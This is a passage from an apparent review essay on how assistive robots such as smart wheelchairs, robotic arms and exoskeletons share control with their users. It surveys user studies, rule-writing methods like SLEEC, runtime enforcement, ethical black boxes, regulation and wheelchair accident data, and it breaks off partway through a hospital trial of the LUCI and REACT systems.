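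Trautman proposes probabilistic blending, which keeps several possible routes until the program has compared each with the user's command. In its simplest form, the program rates each route for safety and efficiency, multiplies that rating by a score for agreement with the user, and takes the route with the highest product. The agreement score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the difference grows. With a tolerance of 20 degrees, a route that differs from the user's heading by x degrees scores e^(−x²/(2 × 20²)). This table uses invented ratings for the same user steering left of the same post.

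| Route | Program's rating | Agreement with user | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 20° right | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The program rates the right-hand route higher but goes left, because the user wants to and the left-hand route is also safe. It cannot choose the collision, which is rated zero. Trautman argues that the method would also have got the robot to the service lift, since it would have kept an unlikely route through the crowd available until the user pointed to it. The lift is a thought experiment, and his 2015 paper reports no experiments.

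Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues tested a practical version in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*. Ten people without disabilities, aged 23 to 30, sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one through a narrow corridor and a doorway. They used a joystick, switches in a headrest and a sip-and-puff tube. The switches and the tube let a user indicate only eight directions, so the program treated a command to turn as approximate and a command to go straight as exact. The table shows the average number of collisions in a run of about five minutes.

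| Controls | No help | Linear blending | Probabilistic blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff tube | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Headrest switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods significantly reduced collisions, except with the joystick, and neither clearly beat the other. Ezeh and colleagues had set up linear blending to give the device nearly all the control close to obstacles, which avoids an even split of control, a danger beside a post. When using the headrest switches, participants preferred linear blending, perhaps because it restricted their movement less. In probabilistic blending, the motors only receive commands that the program considers safe, so the user can choose among safe routes but doesn't have the last word on what counts as safe. The simulated chair still hit things, partly because the program's map was too coarse for tight gaps.

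A designer can avoid mixing the user's commands with the device's by letting the device intervene only when a limit is about to be broken, as a safety filter does. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) considers this kind of safeguard intrusive and favours smooth blending. The drivers in the racing simulator would have found sudden takeovers intrusive, but not small early corrections. Limits also help a user who wants the last word. Because her commands reach the motors unchanged most of the time, she is more likely to notice and object when the device intervenes than she would be with continuous blending, where she may never find out whose command prevailed.

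### Vetoes

The simplest way for a user to object is to stop the device. When Viswanathan and colleagues' wheelchair drove itself, the resident could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher to stop. Designers should have little difficulty accepting this veto in a wheelchair, which can usually stand still safely. A command to go on after the device has refused is more contentious, but dignity of risk requires it, because a user who can only stop the chair cannot make it go down a kerb.

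Even stopping a device can cause problems. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes two participants who grew impatient and interrupted the arm while it was lining itself up with a microwave's button. The arm then pushed off-centre, the door opened only partly, and they had to correct the error by hand.

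Some people cannot reliably press a button or pull a joystick, so researchers try to read commands from electrodes on the scalp. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such systems. One controlled a soft robotic glove by recognising imagined movements and the brain's response to flickering lights. It was right 95.8% of the time with 12 healthy people but only 63.3% of the time with nine stroke patients, the sort of people who might need the glove. Another system let people choose a car's destination with 98.9% accuracy, but each choice took about 26 seconds. In a third study, 53.7% of people could not control a system that relied on imagined movement alone, though everyone could use at least one of the three types tested.

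These figures are for choosing and commanding, so they only roughly indicate how well a device would detect a veto, which may be easier or harder. Suppose a wheelchair checks once a second whether its user wants to stop, and makes mistakes equally often in both directions. With the healthy group's error rate it would stop without reason about 2.5 times a minute, and with the stroke patients' rate 22 times. If the errors were independent, requiring two detections in a row would cut the false stops to about one every ten minutes for the healthy group and eight a minute for the patients, but the chair would then miss 8% of the healthy group's genuine vetoes at the first attempt and 60% of the patients'. At present a brain signal is therefore better suited to a slow choice, such as which room to go to, than to an emergency brake.

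### What users say about control

Viswanathan and colleagues studied ten people from a group often left out of such research. They were aged 62 to 98, lived in three care homes in British Columbia and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Five had already been refused a powered wheelchair. The "intelligent" chair was a mock-up, in which a researcher with a second joystick stood in for the program. Each resident drove 45 trials, attempting five tasks, such as getting into a lift or parking at a table, three times in each of three modes.

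In the basic safety mode, the chair slowed within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped within 30. In the steering mode, it turned away from the obstacle and usually kept moving. In the automatic mode, it drove itself. After each task, the residents ranked the modes, giving 50 rankings in all.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or basic safety | 28 | 9 | 13 |
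| Steering or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or basic safety | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Users preferred the steering mode to each of the others, and these differences were statistically significant. This suggests that users do not always want the least interference, because the steering mode changed their direction, whereas the basic mode only slowed and stopped them. One resident complained that the basic mode was "not really doing much to help", since it left him to find a way round by trial and error. People may resent an override less if it gets them where they were going, which fits Hooker and Kim's view that interference is wrong when it conflicts with a person's plan.

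The people interviewed had very different preferences. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted the automatic mode when his symptoms made movement difficult, but at other times wanted to drive the chair himself. Two residents showed signs of anxiety whenever the chair drove itself. Another would happily have used the automatic mode all day because, she said, she was lazy. A fifth resident often fell asleep while using it and worried that she would forget how to drive. A single setting chosen on the day of delivery would have suited few of them for long.

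The study had no unassisted mode, because the researchers thought it too dangerous for people who had been refused a powered chair, so it cannot show whether the residents would have preferred to drive unaided. The hidden operator also steered almost perfectly, and the residents would have had more to complain about with a real program. Some evidence suggests that a user's involvement makes up for a program's faults. In the *CoNav Chair* trial, people had significantly fewer collisions in shared mode than when the chair drove itself.

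In a larger set of interviews, researchers on a European project asked 123 older people and carers about values directly. The 21 focus groups, held in France, the Netherlands and the UK, discussed imaginary disputes over a robot in the home. In one, a 75-year-old man who falls about once a week does not want his robot to alert his daughters-in-law every time. Participants tended to agree that autonomy often comes before values such as privacy and independence, though in certain cases they put safety first. They preferred compromise and persuasion to letting either side win, and some discussed agreements that the user and the provider could make before the robot arrived. The researchers had already argued that autonomy should have priority, but they did not show participants that argument. The robot in these disputes fetched drinks and gave reminders, so the answers may not apply to a machine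 that can tip its user off a kerb.

Studies of robotic arms have measured what people give up to have control. For *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024), Styler, Deng and colleagues recruited ten veterans at a wheelchair sports event in Portland, Oregon, none of whom had used a robotic arm before. The veterans first made popcorn with the help of automatic movements, which they started by touching a screen, and then with a joystick alone. In a third round, they could ask for any help they liked from a researcher playing the part of the software.

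The task took an average of 328 seconds with automatic help and 940 seconds with the joystick, which also involved nearly ten times as many switches between the arm's control modes. Even so, none of the ten participants preferred the fastest method. Seven liked the joystick best, and three chose the version in which they could ask for help. One veteran said he felt more independent because "my hand is on the joystick". Several said they would welcome automatic help as a backup when they were ill or got stuck.

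This is striking, but the group was unusual. Styler and colleagues acknowledge that the event attracts competitive people, and most of the ten had far better use of their arms than typical owners of such devices. Everyone also used the joystick after the automatic version, when they already knew the task. The challenge of making popcorn once would become a chore if repeated at every meal. The 2024 paper cites an experienced owner who said it could take up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth.

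The 2025 study involved 12 powered wheelchair users, three of whom had severe difficulty using their arms for self-care. The participants made popcorn and fetched a drink, which meant opening a cabinet and filling a cup. With the joystick alone, only 39% of attempts to open the cabinet succeeded within five minutes, compared with more than 90% with automatic help. Automatic help also roughly halved the median workload score, from 50 to 25 out of 100 for the popcorn and from 40 to 23 for the drink. Yet only six participants preferred it, while five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Some who chose the joystick enjoyed trying to beat the machine. Those who chose automatic help valued it for fiddly or repetitive jobs and on days when they were tired.

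The two studies make it hard to defend removing manual control on the grounds that the automatic version performs better. Half of the second group preferred automation, so the studies do not show that people reject it. In both studies, the arm took over only when the user told it to, so they do not show how people feel about a device that takes control without being told to.

### Overrides that the user did not choose

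The mock wheelchair comes closest to an answer, because it intervened without being asked and the residents liked the steering mode. But the residents drove at only about 0.3 metres a second, on five days, with researchers beside them. Someone who tolerates an unnecessary stop during a test may feel differently if it makes her miss a bus.

A better test would follow people in their own homes and neighbourhoods for several months. In some weeks, chosen at random, the chair would always enforce its limits. In the others, it would let the user continue after a second, deliberate command, unless it detected someone in the way. At the end of each day, users would report which interventions they had been glad of. The researchers would also have to track where users went, because someone who had given up on a shop after the chair kept stopping at the door would have few interventions to complain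 about and could easily be mistaken for a satisfied user.

At the end of the trial, the user would choose which version to keep, and she would not lose the chair if she chose the freer one. This guarantee matters most for people who have been refused a powered wheelchair before, because they might accept almost any restriction in order to get about. The results would need to distinguish between unintended commands, dangers to other people and dangers only to the user. If, after months of living with both versions, most users chose the strict one even for dangers only to themselves, the argument from dignity would count for much less in practice. Users who wanted the freer version could still ask why other people's preferences should decide what their own chairs allow.

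## The case for rules settled and audited by people

A wheelchair user who wants to ride down kerbs, a therapist who fears that she will tip over and a manufacturer who fears a lawsuit would each write different rules for her chair. The fifth view is that people like these should settle the trade-offs before she drives it. Engineers then check that the chair follows the agreed rules, and people can use its records to judge afterwards whether it did. The chair does no ethical weighing itself. The rules can include braking limits, but they can also cover other matters, such as when a robot may phone for help.

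Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, give a good reason for leaving hard moral questions to people. Handing such a question to a machine does not end the disagreement about it, because people will then argue about whether the machine should have decided it at all. They think open discussion makes the resulting rules more legitimate, but admit that it may uncover deeper disagreements than expected and that people may have to live with some of them.

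### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues' method produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers are supposed to work out the rules together. The researchers' example is a robot that helps someone dress at home. It has cameras, understands speech and can open and close the curtains.

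The group first lists the principles that matter for the task, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. It then looks for something the robot can detect or do that could stand in for each principle. For instance, an instruction from the user can stand in for her autonomy, and closed curtains for her privacy. This leads to a simple first rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

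Next, the group looks for trouble that the rule might cause. The neighbours might see the user undressed, so autonomy and privacy conflict, and the group has to decide which matters more in this situation. It writes the answer into the rule as an exception and then examines the new rule in the same way. A refusal could upset the user badly, so Townsend and colleagues add a second exception:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
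- unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The last exception is odd because the robot refuses the woman's order if she asks calmly and obeys only if she becomes upset, even though the privacy at stake is her own. Letting her override the refusal by repeating the order would respect her more. But anyone can find this fault by reading three lines, which is an advantage of the method. A user would find it much harder to spot a similar fault in the scores that REACT uses to steer a wheelchair.

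Even the word "unless" needs care. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier formal versions of the curtain rule treated it as "or". This causes trouble when there are two exceptions, because they can be combined in two ways that look alike but are not equivalent. If the user is dressed but distressed and the robot leaves the curtains closed, one version counts this as obeying the rule and the other as breaking it. The paper solves this by attaching a specific action to each exception.

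A robot that follows such rules is an implicit ethical agent, because people have already weighed privacy against autonomy and the robot receives only the result. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can list every exception in advance. They would stop refining a rule when another round of questions no longer makes the group more confident in it, and reopen it when new information arrives. This is a reasonable answer to the Andersons' worry about unforeseen choices, but it is slow, and the user has to live with a bad rule until somebody revises it.

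### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ALMI, a prototype robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its designers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose its tasks, which include helping to cook pasta and calling for help after a fall. Three of the robot's rules have time limits.

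| When | The robot must | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If she is busy, remind her later |
| The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If she does not agree, do not call for 4 minutes |

Each rule looks sensible, but the second and third can conflict. Suppose the user falls and immediately refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards. The fire rule requires a call within two minutes, but her refusal forbids one until four minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The table compares the two bans.

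| Alarm goes off after the fall | Deadline for the call | Time to call with a 4-minute ban | Time to call with a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s | None | 1 min 30 s |
| 1 min 30 s | 3 min 30 s | None | 2 min |
| 2 min 30 s | 4 min 30 s | 30 s | 2 min |

A one-minute ban always leaves the robot time to report a fire, but a user who refuses help can then block the robot's calls for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. It might be better to keep the four minutes and add an exception for smoke, since someone who does not want an ambulance for a fall has not refused the fire brigade. Either change removes the contradiction, and only the people affected can say which is fairer. They would also have to decide what happens after the ban, because the rule does not cover a user who is still on the floor and refusing help an hour later.

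### How software checks the rules

A careful reader could find the conflict among three rules but could easily miss it among thirty. Calinescu and colleagues describe two ways of automating the search. The first translates the rules into a formal language that counts time in ticks. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events for one in which the robot cannot obey both rules of a pair. The same method finds redundant rules, which the robot always obeys by obeying another rule. For example, a rule requiring a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to the two-minute rule.

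The second method translates the whole set of rules into logic. People also list things that must never happen and functions that must remain possible. The rules are insufficient if the program finds a course of events that obeys all of them but includes something that must never happen. They are too restrictive if they rule out every course of events that includes one of the listed functions. Calinescu and colleagues report that ALMI's rule about falls is too restrictive for the robot's purpose.

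*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) turns this second method into a tool that lets people write rules, choose one of five checks and see the cause of any problem highlighted. Its developers tried it with eight stakeholders in a preliminary study. Output from the first method is harder to read, particularly for the lawyers and ethicists who are meant to help write the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a language model to explain conflicts and help people resolve them. The language model works only at the design stage, so a mistaken explanation could mislead the group but would not directly make a device move someone's arm.

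Some conflicts appear only in particular situations. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a system to stop monitoring her vital signs and demands privacy when her assessed risk is high, and who does not agree to the system alerting anyone. The software can detect this conflict but cannot determine whether her privacy or her health should come first. Consistent rules can also be unjust. A rule that keeps a wheelchair user indoors after dark contradicts no other rule, and the software will flag it only if somebody has listed evening outings among the functions that must remain possible, so it matters a great deal who writes such lists.

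### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Writing rules down does not guarantee that a robot will follow them. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that wraps around a robot's own software, monitors the situation and steers the robot back to what the rules permit. It works rather like a safety filter, but enforces permitted behaviour instead of safe distances and speeds. The robot is a humanoid that guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre. It follows nine rules, some of which apply only at certain times, such as during training.

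One rule covers a patient who is not exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks on its screen how he feels and what he would like to do, such as rest for longer or drink some water. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one, so it alerts a nurse instead of encouraging a patient who is in pain. Other rules can set a deadline and a fallback if the robot misses it.

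De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it kept the robot to its rules with negligible delay. People can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot's software. However, the researchers drafted the nine rules themselves and refined them with outside experts, rather than having patients settle them. They also leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming, because they do not want an emergency to depend on the ethical rules.

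A wheelchair would need a similar division of labour. Most of these rules apply over seconds or minutes, but they can still determine which limits the chair's fast layer enforces. One rule might require that if the user pushes the joystick again at a kerb, the chair continues within one second at no more than 1 km/h, unless somebody is in the way. The safety filter would still brake the chair. Everyone would know in advance whose command prevails, and an engineer could test the rule at a real kerb.

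### Starting from the care that people already give

Care-centred value sensitive design begins with what carers and the people they care for do together, whereas SLEEC rules begin with principles. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who with Robbins called for a moratorium on selling supposedly moral robots, developed the method for the people responsible for a robot. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), she writes that it concerns the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not those of robots.

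She was responding to the criticism that ordinary value sensitive design helps designers build values in but gives them no grounds for choosing which ones. Her method takes four values from the ethics of care. Attentiveness means noticing a need, responsibility means taking it on, and competence means meeting it well. Responsiveness concerns how the person receiving the care reacts, which shows whether the care met the need.

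A researcher first visits the place and describes the care as it is, including its faults, then works out how the four values show up in it and who is responsible for what. The researcher next describes the robot, analyses the same care with the robot in it, compares the two and recommends changes. For a feeding arm, the comparison might show that a carer who used to hold the spoon also noticed when a resident was tired or swallowing badly. If the arm frees the carer to leave the room, it may deliver every spoonful competently while nobody notices these problems, and a test that counted spoonfuls would not detect the change.

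Van Wynsberghe limits the method to activities that respond to somebody's need through an exchange between carer and receiver. Helping a person to eat clearly qualifies, but driving oneself to work in a wheelchair probably does not, so the method suits some assistive devices better than others. It was also slow to be put into practice. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a later paper on robots in care, found no empirical study that had followed it.

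### From values to navigation code

Nicolas Landuyt's master's thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, applied the method to a robot's navigation program. He completed it at Delft University of Technology in January 2026, after an internship at a Dutch robotics company. The wheeled robot moves goods along corridors in hospitals and care homes. Like a smart wheelchair, it has to get past people in narrow spaces without hitting or alarming them, though nobody wears or rides it.

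Drawing on interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, Landuyt found that they used the same words for different things. To care staff, responsiveness meant that a patient felt heard, while one engineer described it as pressing a button and hearing a click. The engineers wanted to help patients but had no method for building in values like responsiveness. Their project leader said that they checked for these values at the last moment, "purely because there is no structure now". Van Wynsberghe's steps did not help much, because they go from describing a robot to evaluating it and skip the months of programming in between.

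To fill this gap, Landuyt adapted a hierarchy that turns values into norms and norms into technical requirements.

| Value | Norm for the robot's movement | Technical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | People can see from its motion where it is going | A planner that signals its intentions |
| Attentiveness | People matter more than objects | Costs that depend on how close a person is |
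| Justice | Burdens fall fairly in each setting | Settings that suit the place |

Nurses and engineers can both check the hierarchy, but each step loses part of the value. Responsiveness, for example, started as a patient's sense of being heard and ended as a robot turning in a way people can interpret. Such turns are useful in a corridor, but a robot could make them and still fail to respond to anyone it passed.

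The navigation program compares 250 possible paths twenty times a second, looks three seconds ahead and picks the path with the lowest total cost:

J = w₁ × goal + w₂ × obstacles + w₃ × social momentum

The w's are weights. The first term favours progress towards the destination and the second keeps the robot clear of obstacles. The third penalises changing sides after the robot has started to pass someone on the left or right, which discourages the kind of dithering that made Winfield's early robot save neither of its stand-ins.

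The existing code that Landuyt built on contained two weights that nobody had presented as an ethical choice. Keeping to one side had a weight of −11.0, where the minus sign makes it a reward, and progress towards the goal had a weight of 2.0. He concludes that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency in the robot's decisions. That figure is too exact, because the effect of a weight also depends on how much its term varies. If the politeness term varied by only 0.1 between paths and the progress term by 1, politeness would change the total by 1.1 and progress by 2. But he is right that the weights settled a question of values, and that nobody at a hospital could have changed them without editing the program.

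Landuyt also deliberately made the robot less efficient. It can save time by sliding sideways without turning, but bystanders then can't tell where it is going. Landuyt made it turn first and capped its speed at 0.4 metres a second. Wheelchair designers face a similar choice, since a chair that takes the shortest path may startle its user and the people around it.

### The same movement in two places

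Landuyt then compared his program with the standard one in a busy hallway, a narrow passage and an emergency. The standard program tended to keep to its path and stop late, while his gave way earlier. Twenty people judged videos of both programs. They included seven care workers, four support staff, three engineers, three managers and a doctor.

In the hallway and the passage, people from hospitals strongly preferred the standard program. They considered it predictable and often described the robot that gave way as erratic or inefficient. People from elderly care preferred the robot that gave way because it seemed attentive to residents who could not easily move aside. They thought a robot that stopped and waited was failing to respond. In the emergency, nearly everyone preferred the new program because it cleared the space quickly.

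Nobody could have predicted this from measurements of the movement. Landuyt's program was much smoother, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3 to 4 m/s³ in the first two situations, compared with 12 to 14 for the standard program, yet the hospital group chose the standard one. Tolerance for noise also differed. Hospitals want quiet robots so that patients can rest, but one roboticist said noise often matters little in care homes, where many residents are hard of hearing.

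The study is small, and only two of its twenty participants represented users. The two programs also differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which feature people were reacting to. But the result is plausible, and it counts against any rule meant to hold everywhere. A manufacturer that settled its rules with hospital staff could follow the process faithfully and still produce a robot that seems rude in a care home.

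People can still fix rules in advance if they do so separately for each setting, as De Sanctis and colleagues do for mealtimes and training. A robot porter that stays in one building needs only one set. A wheelchair may go from a care home to a hospital and then to a supermarket in one afternoon, so someone has to switch its rules. The user could do this on a screen, which would be simpler than having the chair infer her values, as it would under Poulsen and Burmeister's attentive framework. But people in the same setting have different preferences. A care-home resident who hates being crowded should not have to accept her neighbours' preferences, so she should be able to change the rules that affect only her.

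Rules for each setting also need checking. A table in Landuyt's thesis recommends a small safety margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, but a later passage recommends the reverse. Whichever is the mistake, the contradiction shows how easily a carefully discussed value can turn into the wrong number, and why somebody has to check what the device actually does.

### A recorder for disagreements

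Aircraft carry flight recorders so investigators can find the cause of a crash. An ethical black box does the same for a robot by recording what its sensors detected, what its program decided and what its motors did. *An 'Ethical Black Box', Learning From Disagreement in Shared Control Systems* proposes one for wheelchairs that share control with their users. It points out that there are ways to investigate physical accidents but none for cases where a chair overrides its user and nobody gets hurt.

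The proposed box records sensor data when the user and program disagree or there is a risk of collision. People can examine the records and judge whether the program was right to take control. Suppose a chair stops in a doorway while its user is pushing the joystick forward. If the record shows a child crossing in front, the override was justified. If it shows only a reflection on a polished floor, the program was wrong and an engineer needs to fix it. Records of near-collisions can also reveal moments when the chair should have intervened but did not.

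Nobody has reported how well this works on a wheelchair, but *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an ethical black box on an exoskeleton that helps its wearer lift things. In February 2024, volunteers acted out an accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, and a box falls on his face. Two other volunteers, who had not been told the story, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and studied the recorded data.

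In the second accident, every reading on the recorder dropped to zero when Paul fell, which proved that the exoskeleton had lost power. Without the recorder, Paul might have taken the blame, because the senior manager had suspected that he was too upset to control the exoskeleton properly. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load if the power fails.

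The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not, but because of an unplanned fault it had captured nothing from the sensors on Paul's muscles. A wheelchair's recorder would have the same weakness. If the sensors miss a glass door, the record will show a clear path, and the user's account may be the only evidence that the door was there.

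The exoskeleton's recorder took readings once a second, which is too slow for a moving wheelchair. At REACT's rate of 40 commands a second, saving the ten seconds around each disagreement would take 400 entries, which are easy to store. Privacy is a harder problem. A full record would show where the user went and perhaps whom she met, and a clinic could use a list of her mistakes to take the chair away. Saving only the moments around a disagreement helps, and it would help more if the user decided who could see them, except when somebody else had been hurt.

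A user may disagree with an override that saves her from a fall, so counting disagreements is not enough to judge a wheelchair. People have to review the individual cases, and the user should be one of the reviewers. She may know, for example, that the obstacle the chair detected was her own dog, which always moves out of the way.

### Standards and law in late 2026

Manufacturers are free to use these methods or ignore them. The standards and laws that apply to their devices mostly cover safety. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, is an exception, but it is only guidance.

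ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, support a person's body or carry people, and it treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard that designers must reduce. It excludes medical devices, so it can cover an exoskeleton for healthy hikers but not one for a paralysed person, which comes under standards for medical equipment. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary, but following such a standard is often the easiest way to show that a product complies with the law.

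In the United States, the FDA puts powered leg exoskeletons in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and sets special conditions for them. Manufacturers must test the software, the battery, the mechanical strength and the accuracy of the safeguards. Their clinical tests must take account of how much supervision the wearer needs and what ground she will walk on. Manufacturers must also train the clinician, the wearer and a companion, and report serious injuries to the FDA. They must show that any manual override works, but they do not have to include one.

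The European Union regulates devices that compensate for a disability as medical devices. Its new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and a medical device that is also a machine must meet the regulation's safety requirements where they are more specific than the medical ones. If a machine's behaviour can change through learning, the manufacturer must enable it to record data about its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. This comes close to requiring an ethical black box, but it would not cover a program like REACT, which does not learn, even though it overrides its user.

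The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside body's approval. A high-risk system must log events automatically, and people must be able to override it or stop it in a safe state. The Act as passed applies these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, devices sold in 2026 do not yet have to comply.

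Some smart wheelchairs may never have to keep the records required by the EU's AI Act. Ordinary powered wheelchairs are in the EU's lowest class of medical device, and their manufacturers generally certify them without outside approval. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which could exclude many safety filters and devices that follow SLEEC rules. People can inspect such rules directly, which makes this gap less serious, but they still need records to check whether a device applied the rules correctly. The records required by the Machinery Regulation are meant for authorities to check. A user who wanted to know why her chair had stopped would probably have to ask the manufacturer for her personal data under EU privacy law, which would help only if the manufacturer had kept any.

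## Does taking control from a wheelchair user prevent accidents?

Rules that let a wheelchair override its user are much easier to defend if doing so prevents accidents. Researchers have mostly tested whether it does by counting how often a chair touches walls and obstacles on a course, but the accidents that matter happen in kitchens, on ramps and at kerbs. The figures on those accidents are old and incomplete, even for ordinary powered wheelchairs.

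### Accidents in ordinary wheelchairs

*SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that only about 10% of wheelchair users have a powered chair, but powered chairs account for 25% of wheelchair accidents. If both numbers describe the same population, people in powered chairs have accidents at about three times the rate of people in manual ones. The difference may be due as much to the users as to the chairs, since people with powered chairs often have more severe impairments. The paper also cites 100,000 recorded accidents involving wheelchair users in the United States in 2006, twice as many as in 1991, and a study of 95 people in which 54.7% had had at least one accident in the previous three years.

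Most manual wheelchair accidents are tips or falls, while collisions are the main problem with powered wheelchairs. About 7.6% of the people affected by wheelchair accidents were bystanders whom a wheelchair had hit. Protecting bystanders is the best reason for overriding a competent user, but it covers only a small part of the harm.

Falls are common too. *Perspectives of wheelchair users with spinal cord injury on fall circumstances* followed 32 people. Four of the nine who used powered chairs fell, as did 13 of the 23 who used manual ones. Safety+Health's *Falls are a real concern for wheelchair and motorized scooter users* describes a survey of 156 full-time users, all recruited because they had a recent history of falls. 96% had fallen in the past year, which therefore can't be taken as the rate for wheelchair users in general. Nearly 95% were afraid of falling again.

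Less is known about care homes. *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care* (Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth, 2023), an audit of incidents in Australia, found very little literature on how to help residents drive safely.

### How LUCI sets its limits

LUCI, a commercial safety filter, limits a wheelchair's speed but never steers. It divides the chair's surroundings and the joystick's directions into the same eight zones. It calculates a limit on driving speed and a limit on turning speed for each zone ten times a second. If there is a wall ahead, LUCI lowers the forward limits, but the user can still back away at full speed.

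LUCI's makers acknowledge that it can miss some hazards. According to a guide in the trade magazine Mobility Management (2021), it may not detect hard objects less than 3 cm across, soft ones less than 6 cm across, or anything moving fast across the chair's path. It is designed to ignore obstacles above the chair's base. Mobility Management also warns that on a slope or at high speed the chair may have too much momentum to stop before a drop-off. This limitation is serious because a fall from a kerb can do far more damage than a bump against a door frame.

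LUCI also stops chairs that are in no danger, such as when a user pushes a door open with the footplates or presses the chair against a surface to steady it while moving to another seat. For these cases, LUCI has an override button, which Mobility Management says ensures that the user "always wins in a disagreement". Any safety benefit therefore depends partly on how often and how wisely people press it.

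### How REACT chooses a direction

REACT, which can also change the chair's direction, acts only when LUCI has already cut the user's command heavily. It averages the last ten limits so that a single bad sensor reading doesn't trigger it. It acts sooner when the chair is moving fast.

The 21 headings that REACT compares are six degrees apart, in a 120-degree cone centred on the direction the user has chosen. Loke and colleagues give the formula that scores each one:

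score = 1.25 × speed limit − 50 × angle

The speed limit is LUCI's limit for that heading, from 0 to 100, and the angle is the difference between that heading and the user's, in radians (60 degrees is about 1.05). REACT picks the heading with the highest score and drives at the user's chosen speed or that heading's limit, whichever is lower.

Loke and colleagues print a plus sign before the angle, but this must be a slip, since they say the score should favour headings close to the user's. The table shows the difference, using invented limits for a user driving towards something straight ahead.

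| Heading | Speed limit | Score with a minus sign | Score with a plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 30° left | 80 | 73.8 | 126.2 |
| 60° right | 90 | 60.1 | 164.9 |

With the minus sign in the formula, REACT turns the chair 30 degrees left. A plus sign would reward REACT for ignoring the user, so it would turn the chair 60 degrees right to gain very little speed.

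Even with the minus sign, the weights favour safety over the user's direction, as Loke and colleagues acknowledge. A 60-degree turn loses 52 points, but a speed limit 42 higher makes up for that. If a user points the chair at a gap with a speed limit of 10, and the only clear way is 60 degrees to one side, REACT will turn that way as long as the limit there is above 52.

"Safety" is a slightly misleading name for what the formula measures. REACT never exceeds LUCI's speed limit in any direction, so a heading with a low limit is mainly slow, and is dangerous only if the sensors are wrong or the chair cannot slow down in time. The program is largely trading off keeping the user moving against keeping her pointed where she wanted to go. A user crossing a busy lobby would probably prefer to keep moving, while one edging up to a desk would probably prefer to keep her heading.

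Users can turn REACT off without turning off LUCI. In the study, each person chose between a switch that stayed where they left it and a button that paused REACT for 30 seconds.

### Four drivers in a hospital

Loke and colleagues tested the system with four men who used powered wheelchairs every day. They chose men with different impairments and wheelchair controls, and planned five visits for each man: one for fitting and first drives, three for the main tests, and one for tasks he chose himself. The men wove between obstacles, reversed, climbed ramps, went through doorways, parked beside a bed and avoided a moving person or robot, while physical therapy sessions went on around them. They did each task without help, with LUCI alone, and with LUCI and REACT together.

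The researchers counted collisions, drop-offs that might tip the chair, and emergency stops by the staff as safety incidents. Clinicians also scored each man's skill. The fourth man completed only one of the main sessions because the chair could not meet his seating needs, so the comparison covers the other three. Each cell below gives the results without help, with LUCI, and with both.

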